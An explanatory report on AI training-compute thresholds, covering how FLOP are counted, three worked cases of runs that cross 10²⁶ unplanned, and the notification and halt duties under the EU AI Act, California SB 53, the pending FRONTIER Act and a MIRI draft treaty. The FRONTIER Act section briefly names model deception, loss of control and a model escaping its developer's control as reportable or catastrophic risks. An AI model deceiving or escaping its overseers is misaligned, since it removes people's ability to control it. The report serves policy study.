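# When an AI training run crosses a compute threshold partway through: liability for the crossing and duties to stop and report

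## How training compute is counted and how a run crosses a threshold unplanned

Training a large AI model takes weeks or months of arithmetic on specialized chips. The total number of operations is called the training compute, and since 2023 governments have used it to pick out the models that need attention. A legal duty begins when training compute reaches a set threshold. The developer may have to notify an authority or test the model, and some draft treaties would require a license or prohibit the training altogether. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold at 10²⁵ operations. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set one at 10²⁶ in October 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

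A developer normally decides the size of a training run before starting it, but may later extend a run that is going well, add further training after some months, or find that its chips do more work per day than it had assumed. An unplanned crossing occurs when a run passes a threshold that the developer had estimated at the start it would stay below. Lawmakers could punish the crossing itself, excuse it when the developer could not have avoided it, tolerate it when it is small, or punish only a developer that fails to stop and report. How sensible each option is depends on how these crossings happen and how early a developer can predict them, which are both largely questions of arithmetic.

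### What training compute measures and why governments use it

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, traditionally by far the largest stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) over trillions of tokens of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Later stages start from the pretrained model. Continued pretraining, much of which developers now call midtraining, repeats the process on new data, such as computer code or long documents. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Throughout, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, from which training can resume.

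Training an AI model involves multiplying and adding numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations. A chip's speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens training compute to the distance a car has traveled.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why regulators use training compute as a proxy for risk. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws. Less error tends to bring more capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if it is misused or fails. Developers can also estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test, and cloud companies can check the figure externally.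 Because compute costs money, a high threshold does not affect small developers.

Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy. They would use it only as a first filter and base the choice of precautions on tests of the model itself. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that this gain is equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months.

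Training compute is a smooth proxy, so an unplanned crossing of 10²⁶ FLOP does not mark any particular change in the model. The training compute of leading models was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, and at that rate an overshoot of 8% corresponds to about three weeks of growth. Some abilities do appear abruptly as models grow, as arithmetic did in OpenAI's GPT-3 at around 2 × 10²² FLOP, although some researchers attribute these jumps to how testers score the answers. A jump could therefore occur within the 8% overshoot, but there is no reason to expect it there rather than in the 8% before the threshold.

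The number of runs near the threshold is growing. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the number of public models above 10²⁶ FLOP at two in April 2025 and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028.

### Two ways of counting

The first method works from the model. Training compute C is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, explains the 6. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP, when the model produces its prediction (the forward pass). Working out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass) costs about twice as much again, 4 FLOP. Many current models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for these P is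 the number in use, the active parameters.

The formula leaves out attention, the part of the computation that compares each token with the others in its passage. The handbook's fuller version adds 12 × layers × internal width × passage length for every token. For a model of 400 billion parameters with 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and passages of 8,192 tokens, this adds about 8% to the total. The increase is smaller in other designs.

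For reinforcement learning, the count rises from 6 FLOP per parameter per token to 8 or 10. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts 2 for generating the model's attempts and 6 for training on them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also includes 2 for a forward pass through a reference model, a fixed copy against which the method compares the model in training. That brings the total to 10, a quarter more FLOP for the same run.

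The second method works from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip, and U the utilization, the share of that peak the run achieves. Utilization always falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data, for each other, and for repairs.

The two methods should give similar totals. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides enough data to compare them. It describes an open model with 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens, for which the first formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pretraining occupied 6,144 Nvidia chips for 21.9 days. At the company's assumed peak speed of 2,250 trillion FLOP per second per chip, they could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The report gives a steady utilization of 21%, which yields 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 64% more than the first method. Using the average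 over all executed steps, 18%, still gives a total 41% too high. Both percentages leave out the time when nothing was running or when the run was redoing work lost in a crash. Only 77% of the calendar time went into steps that survived into the final model. Adjusting the 18% figure for this gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within 9% of the first method. A developer that uses the utilization from its dashboard in the second formula can therefore overstate its compute by about half, even if it counts its chips correctly.

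### What the EU guidelines count, and the error they allow

For years there was no agreed standard for counting training compute. The most detailed official standard is now the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explains the AI Act's threshold and accepts both formulas.

Developers must generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, across every stage. This includes all compute that directly updates the parameters. It also includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and discards all but the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. If a model starts from existing weights or merges several sets of them, the compute used to produce those weights also counts. Every operation counts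 equally, whatever its numerical precision.

Developers may leave out compute used for evaluations, safety testing, and experiments that only informed their staff. They may also leave out compute used to train a larger "teacher" model from which the new model learns, and auxiliary models that score its answers. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later. This recomputation does not count either, even though the chips perform the work.

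The Commission asks for an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgment, accurate to within 30%. This margin applies to the estimate and does not raise the threshold. It is still wide compared with the cases that follow. If the threshold is 10²⁶, a run with an honest, acceptable estimate of anything above 7.7 × 10²⁵ may already have exceeded it.

### Three runs that cross 10²⁶

**Case A, the extended run.** A developer plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters, all of them active, on 38 trillion tokens. The planned compute is 6 × 400 billion × 38 trillion, or 9.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Toward the end, the model is still improving and the team has more good data, so it extends the run to 45 trillion tokens. This raises the total to 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the run crosses the 10²⁶ threshold at 41.7 trillion tokens.

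Developers commonly change training runs partway through. Reflection AI sets the order of its training data before a run starts, but when valuable new data arrive, it replaces the data the run hasn't yet used, a procedure it calls tail-patching. It did this for the last fifth of Beam's pretraining to change the mix of data, but the same procedure would also work for extending a run.

**Case B, continued pretraining.** A developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Some months later it continues pretraining on new data, using another 1.5 × 10²⁵, and then adds 1 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. No single stage reaches the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the total crosses it halfway through the reinforcement learning and ends at 1.05 × 10²⁶.

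**Case C, underestimated efficiency.** A developer books 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days. Each has a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP (trillion FLOP) per second. At the expected 35% utilization, the run would use 9.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The engineers reach 42%, which raises the total to 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the run crosses the 10²⁶ threshold on day 93.

In case C, higher utilization raises the total compute only if the run ends on a set date. If the developer has instead fixed the number of tokens, the total is the same at any utilization, and at 42% the run ends after 83 days instead of 100. Beam's pretraining had a fixed number of tokens, since its data were complete and in order before training began. For case C to happen, the developer must keep training on new data after using the planned amount, presumably because it has paid for the remaining 17 days. This is easier in reinforcement learning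 than in pretraining, because the model generates its own training data, so the data don't run out.

### How well developers can forecast utilization

Figures published since August 2025 range from under 8% to 85%. They include Reflection AI's and those in four papers. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes the continued training of an open model for legal and other professional work. *Mecellem Models* (2026) covers Turkish legal models, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) covers filtering dangerous material out of training data, and *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) covers measuring efficiency across many chips at once.

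| Source | Training | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | Pretraining, 6,144 GB300 chips | 21% steady, 18% average over executed steps |
| Reflection AI | Midtraining, passages of 32,000 and 512,000 tokens | 13.7% and 7.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Continued pretraining, B200 chips | 85% |
| Chen and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, two stages | 35% ± 16.5 and 56% ± 19.3 |
| *Mecellem Models* | Continued pretraining, H100 chips | 19–21% (medians) |
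| *Deep Ignorance* | Training runs on H100 chips | 56% |
| *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* | Image and video model, 256 GB200 chips | 26%, or 33% with recomputation |

The 85% figure is somewhat suspect. *Deep Ignorance* cites a practical maximum for the H100 of 794.5 teraFLOP per second, which is 80% of the advertised peak. The B200 is a different chip, but a real training run above 80% would still be remarkable. The 85% may describe how busy the chips were rather than how much useful arithmetic they did.

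Most of the spread comes from differences between developers, chips and kinds of training, so it overstates the uncertainty for a developer that needs to predict only its own run. In *Deep Ignorance* the average speed was 558 teraFLOP per second with a standard deviation of 1.86, a third of one percent of the average. Reflection AI ran the final configuration at reduced scale before committing the full cluster, and compared the time per step with its estimate. Such a rehearsal is meant to catch errors like the one in case C, where the developer expected 35% and achieved 42%.

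A developer that extrapolates from a small rehearsal will more often overestimate the compute of the full run than underestimate it, because utilization tends to fall as a run spreads over more chips and they spend more time communicating. Software improvements are one reason a run can exceed its estimate. Reflection AI cut the time per step by 10% by replacing a single component. When it relaunched Beam with its accumulated fixes for the last fifth of the steps, the share of time spent on productive work rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. That meant 26% more training per day, compared with the 20% jump in case C.

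The other source is an assumption that utilization will be low. Chen and colleagues report a total of 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 2.2 times what a "conservative" assumption of 30% utilization throughout would have given. Assuming low utilization is cautious when planning how long training will take, but reckless when a run must stay under a threshold, because it underestimates the compute. A company can easily reuse its scheduling assumption when checking whether a run will stay under the threshold.

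Measurement errors matter as well as forecasting errors. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* reports a training job whose software showed 26% utilization while the chips' own counters showed 34%. Recomputation explained nearly all of the gap. Under the EU annex the lower number is the right one, so a developer that relied on its hardware counters would overstate its compute by about 30% and might report a crossing that had not occurred. Undercounting is more dangerous because a developer could miss a real crossing.

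### The growing share of reinforcement learning

In 2024 it was reasonable to treat training compute as pretraining compute. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Under such a rule, case B would hardly ever arise.

Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has grown quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model of early 2025, took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, and that OpenAI raised its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. In 2026 Reflection AI used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days of pretraining, then about 10,500 chips for about four weeks of reinforcement learning. If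 the whole fleet ran throughout, reinforcement learning took roughly 2.2 times as many chip-days as pretraining. Its share of the FLOP is harder to estimate and probably lower than its share of chip-days, because about 80% of the reinforcement learning chips were generating text, which tends to use little of a chip's arithmetic capacity. In the Thomson project, reinforcement learning made up 44% of the compute that Chen and colleagues added to the open model.

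Not every developer works this way. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), reinforcement learning accounts for under 2% of the listed chip-hours. But a developer planning a frontier model can no longer treat the later stages as negligible. If the company in case B had added 14% to its pretraining compute to cover everything afterward, it would have expected to end at 9.1 × 10²⁵.

Reinforcement learning is also the stage that developers forecast least accurately. Chen and colleagues attach a margin of ±16.5 points to their 35%, almost half the figure. They attribute the variance to the mix of short, diverse tasks and to the wait for scores. If both reinforcement learning stages erred in the same direction by that margin, the project's total would move by about 16%, which is within the Commission's margin but more than enough to push any of the three cases over the threshold.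 Developers also have a strong temptation to continue at this stage, since Reflection AI saw Beam's abilities still rising with more reinforcement learning and no sign of a plateau.

### How much warning a developer has

Runs of this size approach the threshold gradually. In case C, each day of training adds about 1.1% of the threshold, so a developer that checks its total at 90% has about nine days before the crossing.

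Nine days is also a pessimistic figure, because a developer can measure utilization from the start and doesn't have to wait until the run reaches 90% of the threshold. If the developer in case C measures 42% in the first week and uses it to project the run's total compute, it knows the run will have crossed the threshold by day 100, and it has about 86 days to decide what to do.

A gain in efficiency partway through leaves less time before the crossing. Suppose case C runs at the planned 35% until a relaunch raises the daily output by 26%, as Beam's did. If this happens on day 80, the gain has only 20 days to add up, and the run ends at 9.4 × 10²⁵ without crossing the threshold. For the run to cross within its 100 days, the improvement has to arrive by about day 56, which leaves at least 44 days before the crossing. A gain on day 80 would have to lift utilization from 35% to 55% for the run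 to cross, and it would still leave close to three weeks.

In case A, whoever approves an extension to 45 trillion tokens can calculate that day that the run will cross the threshold at 41.7 trillion. If the original 38 trillion took 100 days, the crossing would come nine or ten days after the planned end. The developer in case B has even more warning. Its total is 9.5 × 10²⁵ when continued pretraining ends, so any reinforcement learning budget above 5 × 10²⁴ will cross the threshold.

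All this assumes that somebody keeps a running total of the compute used. The European Commission expects developers to do so if their first estimate falls below the threshold, so that they can notify in time. Keeping count is not hard for a developer, because the number of parameters is known exactly and the software logs every batch of tokens. Outsiders are less able to track the total, and Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU and US rules have relied on figures that developers report themselves. H100 chips already contain operation counters, but caps that would halt a run automatically still need years of development.

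### Error, decision and doubt

In all three cases, the planned compute was below 10²⁶ and the actual compute was above it. The cases differ in what the developer got wrong, if anything.

Case C starts with a forecasting error, but within days of starting the run the developer can replace the assumed utilization with a measured one. If training still continues to day 93, the error explains why the plan looked lawful but not why the run crossed the threshold, because by then the developer either knew the new total or had stopped checking.

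In case A, the estimate of 9.1 × 10²⁵ was correct for the planned run, but the developer then chose a different run. Most of case B also resulted from choices, since each stage began with a separate decision. These crossings were unplanned only relative to the first estimate, and a law that excused them for that reason would reward developers for estimating early and revising often.

A developer can check its total every day and still not know whether it has crossed the threshold if it is unclear what counts. Case B is a crossing under the AI Act's cumulative rule, but the total would be 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP if only the original pretraining counted, as Heim and Koessler preferred. Suppose instead that the reinforcement learning had been smaller, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using 8 FLOP per parameter per token. The total would be 1.01 × 10²⁶ if the compute used to generate text for the model's own training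 counts, and 9.95 × 10²⁵ if only the parameter updates count. The Commission's rule on synthetic data suggests that generating the text counts, though it does not mention reinforcement learning by name.

Synthetic data can move the total further than that. If one trillion of the 38 trillion tokens in case A came from a model of the same size, and the developer kept one sample in ten, that model would have generated ten trillion tokens. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and raises the original plan from 9.1 × 10²⁵ to 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP before any extension. Counting attention could add about as much again, depending on the model's design, and the two together would put the original plan over the threshold.

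Developers' records show that the boundaries of the count are unsettled. The ledger in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* leaves out retries, discarded runs and translation by models. The EU annex would let a developer omit failed experiments, but probably not translation that produced private training data, and it does not mention work lost in a crash and then repeated. Chen and colleagues include the chips on which a second model scored the answers, about 6% of their total. The Commission excludes the training of such models but does not mention running them.

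More careful monitoring does not resolve doubts of this kind. A developer can ask the authority for a ruling or leave a margin below the threshold. To allow for a 30% error, it would plan for no more than 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and give up almost a quarter of the compute it could lawfully use.

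## What AI laws and draft treaties require when a run crosses

The AI laws now in force in Europe and the United States give a developer new duties once its model crosses a compute threshold. They penalize neglect of those duties but not the crossing itself. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending US House bill, would do the same. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a much stricter draft treaty, which would forbid the largest runs and require a government that discovers one to halt it. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of AI far smarter than people until someone knows how to make it safe.

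| Instrument | Threshold (FLOP) | When duties begin | Must training stop? | What is punishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10²⁵ | Notice within two weeks of the crossing, or of learning that it will happen | No | Silence, and neglect of the safety duties that follow |
| California SB 53 (in force) | 10²⁶ | At the start of training if the developer intends to cross, otherwise once it does | No | Failing to publish or report, false statements |
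| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (pending) | 10²⁶ | Incident reporting at the crossing, registration of large developers 90 days later | Only under an emergency order | Neglect of those duties, defiance of an order |
| MIRI draft treaty (proposal) | 10²² and 10²⁴ | Before training starts | Yes | The crossing itself |

### The EU AI Act: notify the Commission and carry on

Article 51 of the AI Act creates a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which face stricter rules. A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

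Under Article 52(1), the developer must notify the European Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The two-week period begins when training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, even if no one at the company has noticed, or earlier, sometimes by months, if it is already known that the run will cross.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer estimates its compute before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate meets the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If the estimate falls short, the developer must keep a running total of its compute, and a forecast of the final total, for the rest of the model's life. The Commission justifies the early deadline by citing a recital of the AI Act, according to which companies allocate compute well in advance and so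 can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

The guidelines are also a little stricter than the Act. They call for notice before training ends if the developer "can reasonably foresee" that the model is reasonably likely to meet the threshold. That wording covers a company that should have known, whereas the Act's phrase "it becomes known" arguably doesn't. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

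The difference matters for a run like case C, in which the chips do more work than planned. At full size, the planned compute is far above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer would have notified before starting. Scaled down tenfold, to 3,000 chips and a plan of 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the run crosses the threshold unplanned and reaches 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP after 100 days. A developer that measures its utilization in the first week and intends to train for the full 100 days knows on day 7 that it will cross. It must notify by day 21, which is 72 days before the crossing. Under the Act's wording alone, a developer that never checks would have until day 107, a week after the run has ended. The Commission's foreseeability test removes most of the advantage of not checking.

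In a scaled-down case A, the reporting period starts on the day someone approves the extension. In case B, labeling further training as a new stage does not restart the compute count, because the Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of the large pretraining run as part of the same model's life, even after release.

The short notification gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how the developer estimated it. The developer does not have to pause the run or wait for a reply. But its safety duties apply as soon as the model meets the threshold, so a developer that learns of the crossing only when it happens may be required to assess the model's risks for up to two weeks before the Commission learns of the run.

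A developer can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the duties continue while the Commission decides. Citing safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day it informs the developer.

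This procedure offers some relief after a small crossing. In judging whether a model is among the most advanced, the Commission considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold, and it expects the capabilities of "the most advanced models" to keep rising. A developer that ends at 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, when the leading models use more than ten times as much, has a reasonable case that its model is not among them. The relief depends on the model and not on how the crossing happened, so a company that crossed on purpose could claim it too.

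### What the EU can fine, and whom

If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and impose a fine under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

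Article 101 also requires the Commission to find that a company infringed the Act intentionally or negligently before fining it. A developer that crosses unknowingly is in breach once two weeks have passed, but the Commission can fine it only if its ignorance was at least careless. Suppose a developer's documented estimate was 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the true figure was 1.05 × 10²⁵. The error is well within the 30% that the Commission allows for estimates, and it would be hard to call the developer negligent. Negligence would be much easier to establish if the developer had made one estimate before the run and then stopped counting compute.

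In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, rather than fines, as its preferred tool. If these fail, it can demand information, obtain access to the model for testing, require measures against risks, and have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers concern the model's risks and its availability on the market, and none expressly lets the Commission stop a training run.

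The Act also applies only to companies that place a model on the EU market. A developer that crosses the threshold with a model it never offers there may have no duties to the Commission. However, the Commission also treats internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

The EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed the dates for high-risk AI systems, added two prohibitions and gave the Commission's AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amending regulation. Separately, the Commission can change the compute threshold without new legislation, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the year's priorities. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers'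 outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and EU governments. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. A higher threshold would spare many developers from having to give notice, but unplanned crossings would then occur in larger and more expensive runs.

### When another company does the later training

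The cumulative count works differently when one company continues training another company's model. The European Commission treats the second company as the provider of a new model only if its own training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission reasons that a change of this size is likely to alter the model's risks in ways the first company could not have foreseen. If the original model was already in the systemic-risk class, a company that passes the one-third mark must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

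In case B, the original pretraining used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the later stages added 2.5 × 10²⁵, or 31%. If a second company had carried out the later stages, it would have stayed just under the limit of 2.7 × 10²⁵ and had nothing to report. But if the second company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This limit is one eighth of the other, and the same training would far exceed it.

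The one-third rule also leaves a gap. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold, and a second company adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total is now 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. But the second company added only 22% of the original compute, so it does not count as a provider, and the first company's own model is still below the threshold. Under the Commission's criterion, apparently neither company has to notify the Commission. The Commission calls the criterion indicative and could depart from it, and it can also classify a model based on its capabilities. It acknowledges that few modifications are currently large enough to meet the criterion.

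### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It covers anyone who has trained, or "initiated the training" of, a model for which they have used or intend to use more compute than that. A developer that plans a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore a "frontier developer" on the first day, when it has used almost no compute.

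A threshold based on intended compute does not cover a run that the developer sincerely expects to finish below it, but it can cover the run later if the plan changes. In case A, the developer's intended compute rises above 10²⁶ FLOP on the day it approves the extra data, weeks before the run crosses the threshold. Case C is less clear because the developer never decides to train a larger model. But once it has measured its utilization and chosen to keep the chips busy until day 100, it is hard to call the resulting total unintended.

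SB 53 requires little of a developer whose training run crosses the compute threshold. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) calls the bill's approach "very light-touch". A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, and a transparency report for each model it releases. A smaller company that reaches the threshold must publish only a high-level transparency report. The law sets no standard for what the precautions must be. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish, fail to report an incident, make false statements or break their own framework. No provision requires them to announce that a run has crossed 10²⁶ operations or to interrupt it.

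New York's RAISE Act likewise puts duties only on developers, as CSIS, a Washington research institute, notes in *Toward a Federal Framework*. RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California's deadline depends on the incident's severity. Both deadlines apply only after something has gone wrong with a model, so an unplanned crossing in an otherwise normal run would not trigger them.

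Illinois passed SB 315 shortly before two members of Congress released a federal draft in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Trahan's office, groups the Illinois law with California's and New York's as closely related statutes. It mentions them because the July text of the federal bill would block states from imposing their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks.

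### The federal bills

The only US federal reporting duty tied to training compute came from Executive Order 14110, now revoked. It required companies to tell the government if they were developing, or intended to develop, a model above its threshold. Congress has not replaced that requirement.

The most detailed candidate is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that on July 23 the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and other committees, where it was still pending in September.

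The FRONTIER Act borrows California's phrase, "trained, or initiated the training of", but omits the reference to intended compute. This makes it unclear when the duties begin, because the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. No such model exists on the first day of a run, however large the plan, and a run that stops at 9.9 × 10²⁵ never produces one. Since "initiated" must have some function, it presumably covers runs that the developer expects to cross. For an unplanned crossing, the safest reading is that the duties begin when the total passes 10²⁶. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, also dates the basic duties from the first day above the threshold. It notes that the bill sets no minimum revenue for these duties, so they would apply even to a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell.

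Those basic duties are modest. A frontier developer must publish a report on each model at release. It must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, or within 24 hours of discovering one that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The bill defines these incidents as unauthorized access to the model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and certain kinds of deception by the model. Crossing the threshold is not one of them, so a developer could cross it and finish training without telling anyone.

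The bill does require "large" frontier developers to register. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years may not develop or operate a frontier model without a disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the company pays a fee. Unlike a license, the registration does not require government approval.

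A newly qualifying developer also has 90 days to file a registration statement. If the developer in case C became a large frontier developer by crossing on day 93, it would have to register by day 183, almost three months after training had ended. If it had already registered because of an earlier model, it would not have to file again for the new crossing, since the statement covers the company and not its individual runs. The penalty for developing a frontier model without registration is $10,000 a day, which is small for a company that has spent a billion dollars on AI.

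Other breaches of the reporting and transparency duties carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, so a developer that misses the 90-day deadline for publishing its risk framework would face up to $30 million a month. This penalty is for delay in meeting a duty that the crossing created. A developer that publishes on time pays nothing, regardless of how it crossed the threshold.

Under Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as the model assisting with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

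The procedure starts with a provisional order. The Secretary must normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if there is no time. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lapses after 45 days at the latest. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on new findings. Violating an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, a thousand times the penalty for failing to register. Anyone who willfully violates an order faces up to ten years in prison.

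Compute does not trigger these orders, but it determines who can receive them, because the Secretary can issue them only to frontier developers and only about frontier models. The Secretary probably could not halt a run that looked dangerous at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP unless the developer planned to go further. An unplanned crossing therefore has one serious consequence, which is that the Secretary can now order the developer to halt if there is evidence of danger.

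The bill also lets the regulator raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so a change in the rule cannot put a run in progress over the threshold. Any change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

By December 2026, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and two competing proposals had appeared. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared the three that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, as Trahan's July text would have. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies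 and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

The moment of crossing matters less when approval is required at release, as in the MONITOR Act. The developer can finish the run and then ask for permission, but it risks having paid for a model it might not be allowed to sell. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would similarly require developers whose systems cross a compute threshold to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, as Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

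### A draft treaty that forbids the crossing

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to supervise AI training. Their draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (the Strict Threshold). Because many existing models were trained with more compute than that, a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. Runs between 10²² FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and the applicable limit need approval, and smaller runs are unrestricted.

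These numbers are far below those in the enacted laws. The Strict Threshold is a tenth of the EU's figure and a hundredth of California's, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would exceed it. The draft explains that its limits are this low because better algorithms will make models of a given size more capable and nobody can predict which size will be dangerous.

The government reports the planned run to the technical body and supplies the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing before training can start. The technical body also approves in advance a list of small changes that the developer may make during the run. An extension like the one in case A would presumably need new approval unless it was on that list. During the run, the technical body can ask for checkpoints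 and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

Under Article IV(2)(g), a government that discovers a run over the thresholds "must report this training run" to the technical body and halt it if it is still going. The run may resume only with the technical body's approval. The draft sets no deadline in days, unlike the EU, which allows two weeks, and it does not distinguish between a secret project and a company that miscounted its compute.

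The consequences depend on which threshold the run has crossed. If a developer planned to use 9 × 10²¹ FLOP but passed 10²², the technical body can inspect the run and let it continue, because runs of that size are lawful with permission. The treaty bans runs that pass 10²⁴ FLOP. To let one resume, the technical body would have to raise the threshold or use its power to exempt activities that it considers safe, such as medical technology. The United States or China could veto either decision.

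At the planned 35% utilization, the 30,000 chips of case C would reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in 16 minutes and the upper threshold of 10²⁴ in about 27 hours. A company with that much hardware could easily overshoot before anyone checked the count, which is one reason for putting inspectors on site. The draft allows unmonitored clusters of at most 16 H100 chips or their equivalent. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They argue that hobbyists training small models would therefore not cross even the lower threshold by accident.

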